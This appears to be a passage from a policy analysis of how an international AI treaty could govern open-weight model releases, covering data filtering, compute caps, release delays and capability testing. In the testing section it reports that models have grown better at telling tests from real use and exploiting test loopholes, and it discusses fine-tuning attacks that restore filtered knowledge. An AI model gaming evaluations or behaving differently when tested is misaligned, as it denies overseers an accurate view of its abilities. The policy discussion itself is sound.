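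However, the filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied to them, for example through a search tool. The attack also used only about 1.2e19 FLOP, less than a thousandth of the compute used to train the models, and a determined government could use far more. The models themselves took about 2e22 FLOP to train, a fiftieth of the strictest cap, and larger ones may be better at working out what the filter removed. Filtering is also harder to apply to cyber skills, because defenders and attackers need much the same knowledge to find flaws. Even so, a treaty could reasonably require filtering for biology, since it appears to reduce the models' usefulness to recipients very little.

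### Attackers and defenders

Attackers already use open models. In November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The agency said attacks had become cheaper largely because attackers could combine widely available hacking software with cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones. But the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses, and their tools didn't let them do anything a typical attacker couldn't already do. Because the agency cited resold access as well as open models, its report also doesn't show how many attacks would have happened if nobody had published the weights.

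In a controlled test described in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) gave the open model GLM-5.3 security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet delivered to users. The model turned them into working attacks on six releases of the browser, for roughly $1,000 each. Users could not have blocked these attacks by updating promptly, because the update had not yet reached them.

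Open models help defenders too. Hugging Face's staff, for example, used GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in. The company's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems built to stop one attack can stop millions more. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Henry Papadatos of the non-profit SaferAI calls this overstated. He says a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, which is faster than a hospital can.

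Papadatos's argument is more convincing for poorly staffed institutions, which include many of those the treaty's offer is meant to help. A country's hospitals face attackers from all over the world, whatever their own government has signed. Lambert (2026) describes in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* how the flood of vulnerability disclosures in October 2026 strained even well-funded response teams, and he expects the rise in known flaws to take a long time to level off. A treaty that gives a ministry a capable model should also provide staff to keep the ministry's systems up to date.

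### Help for a state that breaks the treaty

A released model would also give a treaty violator a better starting point. It might save little computation, since a violator secretly training to 1e26 FLOP would save at most 1% by building on a model trained with 1e24. A large open model from before the treaty could save more. Llama 3.1, for example, took about 3.8e25 FLOP. Any capable model would also reduce the time and expertise the violator needed, and could help write software and prepare training data.

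A violator who trains a released model further is a bigger concern than one who tries to build a much larger model. The November draft limits such further training to 1e23 FLOP, but sixteen H100s could reach that limit in about ten weeks, and inspectors might never find them. If further training can add as much ability as a tenfold increase in pre-training compute, it could make a released model dangerous if that model starts less than tenfold below the dangerous level.

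Tse and colleagues leave loss of control out of their list of risks because they see no substantial evidence that publishing weights increases that risk more than releasing a closed model does. That may be right for today's models, but a treaty changes the comparison because it only works if nobody can use what is publicly available to reach superintelligence with little compute.

### When similar models already circulate

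Defenders of open release reply that one more model adds little risk if people can already download others like it. Researchers call this added risk the release's marginal risk, and it is the right quantity to consider. The argument supports the treaty's offer in the early years. At the threefold rate, new models trained under a cap of 1e24 FLOP would be weaker than existing open ones for about two years, so publishing them would give attackers almost nothing new except lower running costs.

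The reply weakens as the treaty goes on. If methods improve threefold a year and a company publishes a model every month, each model has about 10% more effective compute than the last. No single release looks important, yet after 4.2 years the total increase is a hundredfold. Zhang notes that comparisons of marginal risk need an agreed baseline, which is often hard to establish. A treaty could set one by requiring every release to be measured against the open models available on the day the treaty took effect.

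A treaty also changes who is responsible for the models in circulation. Today a company can fairly defend a release by saying that a competitor abroad will publish a similar model within months. If a treaty limited releases in both the United States and China, it would bind most of those competitors too. The argument would still apply to models that attackers could steal or train in secret, and Commey treats the time adversaries need to find such substitutes as an input to the decision. But frontier states could not justify a release by pointing to equivalents they had themselves agreed to allow.

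### Why lowering the cap comes too late

If models turn out to be more dangerous than members expected, lowering the cap will not affect models that companies have already published. People can also keep improving those models with methods discovered later. A model that passes every test in 2028 will still be on people's computers in 2033, when better software and cheaper chips may make it much more useful to an attacker.

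Members could instead lower the cap every year to cancel out the improvement in methods. The table shows how far the cap would have to fall from 1e24 FLOP, and how long sixteen H100s would need to reach each new cap.

| Years after the treaty begins | Cap if methods improve 3-fold a year | Time on sixteen H100s | Cap if they improve 10-fold | Time on sixteen H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1e24 | 2 years | 1e24 | 2 years |
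| 2 | 1.1e23 | 80 days | 1e22 | 7 days |
| 4 | 1.2e22 | 9 days | 1e20 | under 2 hours |

Within four years, a cluster too small for inspectors to find reliably could break the cap in days or hours. Lowering the cap can therefore extend the margin only temporarily. Improving hardware makes matters slightly worse. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that the computation a dollar buys grows about 1.3-fold a year.

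### A lower limit for release than for training

A treaty could let companies train larger models than they may publish. Suppose the cap on training is 1e25 FLOP, the limit for publishing weights is 1e24, and models become dangerous at 1e26. At the threefold rate, a company's unpublished models would reach the dangerous level after 2.1 years and its published ones after 4.2. Developers would thus find a dangerous ability about two years before it reached the public, in a model they could still withhold.

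This warning period is the main advantage of separate limits, but recipients would be left with published models no better than under a cap of 1e24 for everyone. If members also lowered the release limit every year to keep published ability constant, the models recipients get would not become more capable over time. Recipients would still get smaller models that did the same work on cheaper machines, which could be very useful to a ministry with two chips.

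Distillation would undermine the arrangement unless the rules covered it. A company could train a teacher model with 1e25 FLOP and publish a student model that took far less compute to train but kept most of the teacher's ability. The release limit would have to count the teacher's training compute as well, or inspectors would have to judge the student by its abilities.

### Delaying release

Under a waiting period, companies would publish each model a fixed time after training it. If effective compute triples each year, a one-year delay leaves published models with a third of the effective compute of the newest ones. It also postpones every later release by a year, so a margin of 4.2 years becomes 5.2. Whether anybody uses the extra time to prepare matters more.

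Anthropic's handling of Claude Mythos Preview in 2026 shows what delaying a model's wider release can achieve. Anthropic first gave the model only to selected defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software, according to Fasano and colleagues. About five months after the announcement, GLM-5.3 made similar abilities available to everyone. That was enough time to find thousands of flaws, but suppliers still had to fix them and users had to install the fixes.

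Delaying a model's release by a few months would help much less against biological threats than against cyberattacks. A software company can send a fix to millions of machines in a day, while governments need years to expand vaccine production or screening of DNA orders. A dangerous biological ability is therefore a reason to withhold a model's weights indefinitely, or to train it without the relevant knowledge.

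### Testing what models can do

Capability tests address the weakness of compute limits by measuring a model's abilities directly. Özcan and colleagues propose basing how openly a model is released on how well its developer has shown it to be safe. Under a treaty, a joint technical body could test every model above a certain size and approve for publication only those that stayed below agreed capability levels in biology, cyberattacks and AI research. The testers would have to examine modified versions of the models, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, and test models with tools and plenty of time to reason.

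Tests can reveal a danger but cannot prove that a system is safe, as the machine-learning researcher David Krueger told Canadian legislators in a statement that Zhang quotes. Anthropic, which tests its models extensively, could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help a moderately well-funded state programme to develop weapons of mass destruction. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become better at distinguishing tests from real use and at exploiting loopholes in tests. AISI says that it probably underestimated open models slightly because it did not try to get their best performance.

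Testers should therefore set the highest score they allow a safety margin below the dangerous level. If improvements made after release can raise a model's capability as much as a tenfold increase in training compute would, a published model should score no higher than one trained with a tenth of the compute at which models become dangerous. If that threshold is 1e26 FLOP, the treaty caps training at 1e24 FLOP, and training methods become three times as efficient each year, this rule would stop new releases after about 2.1 years, unless developers found a way to leave out the dangerous abilities.

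This would be hard on states that had joined for a steady supply of better models. Members could reduce the problem by judging each field separately, so that a model for translation or medical advice could be released if its developer had removed its dangerous knowledge of biology and it was weak at cyberattacks. They could also use a shared computing centre to run models that failed the tests, since operators there could refuse requests and watch for abuse. Members would have to agree in advance what to do when results were unclear. Since nobody can undo a release, the sensible default is to keep the weights private until further testing settles the question.
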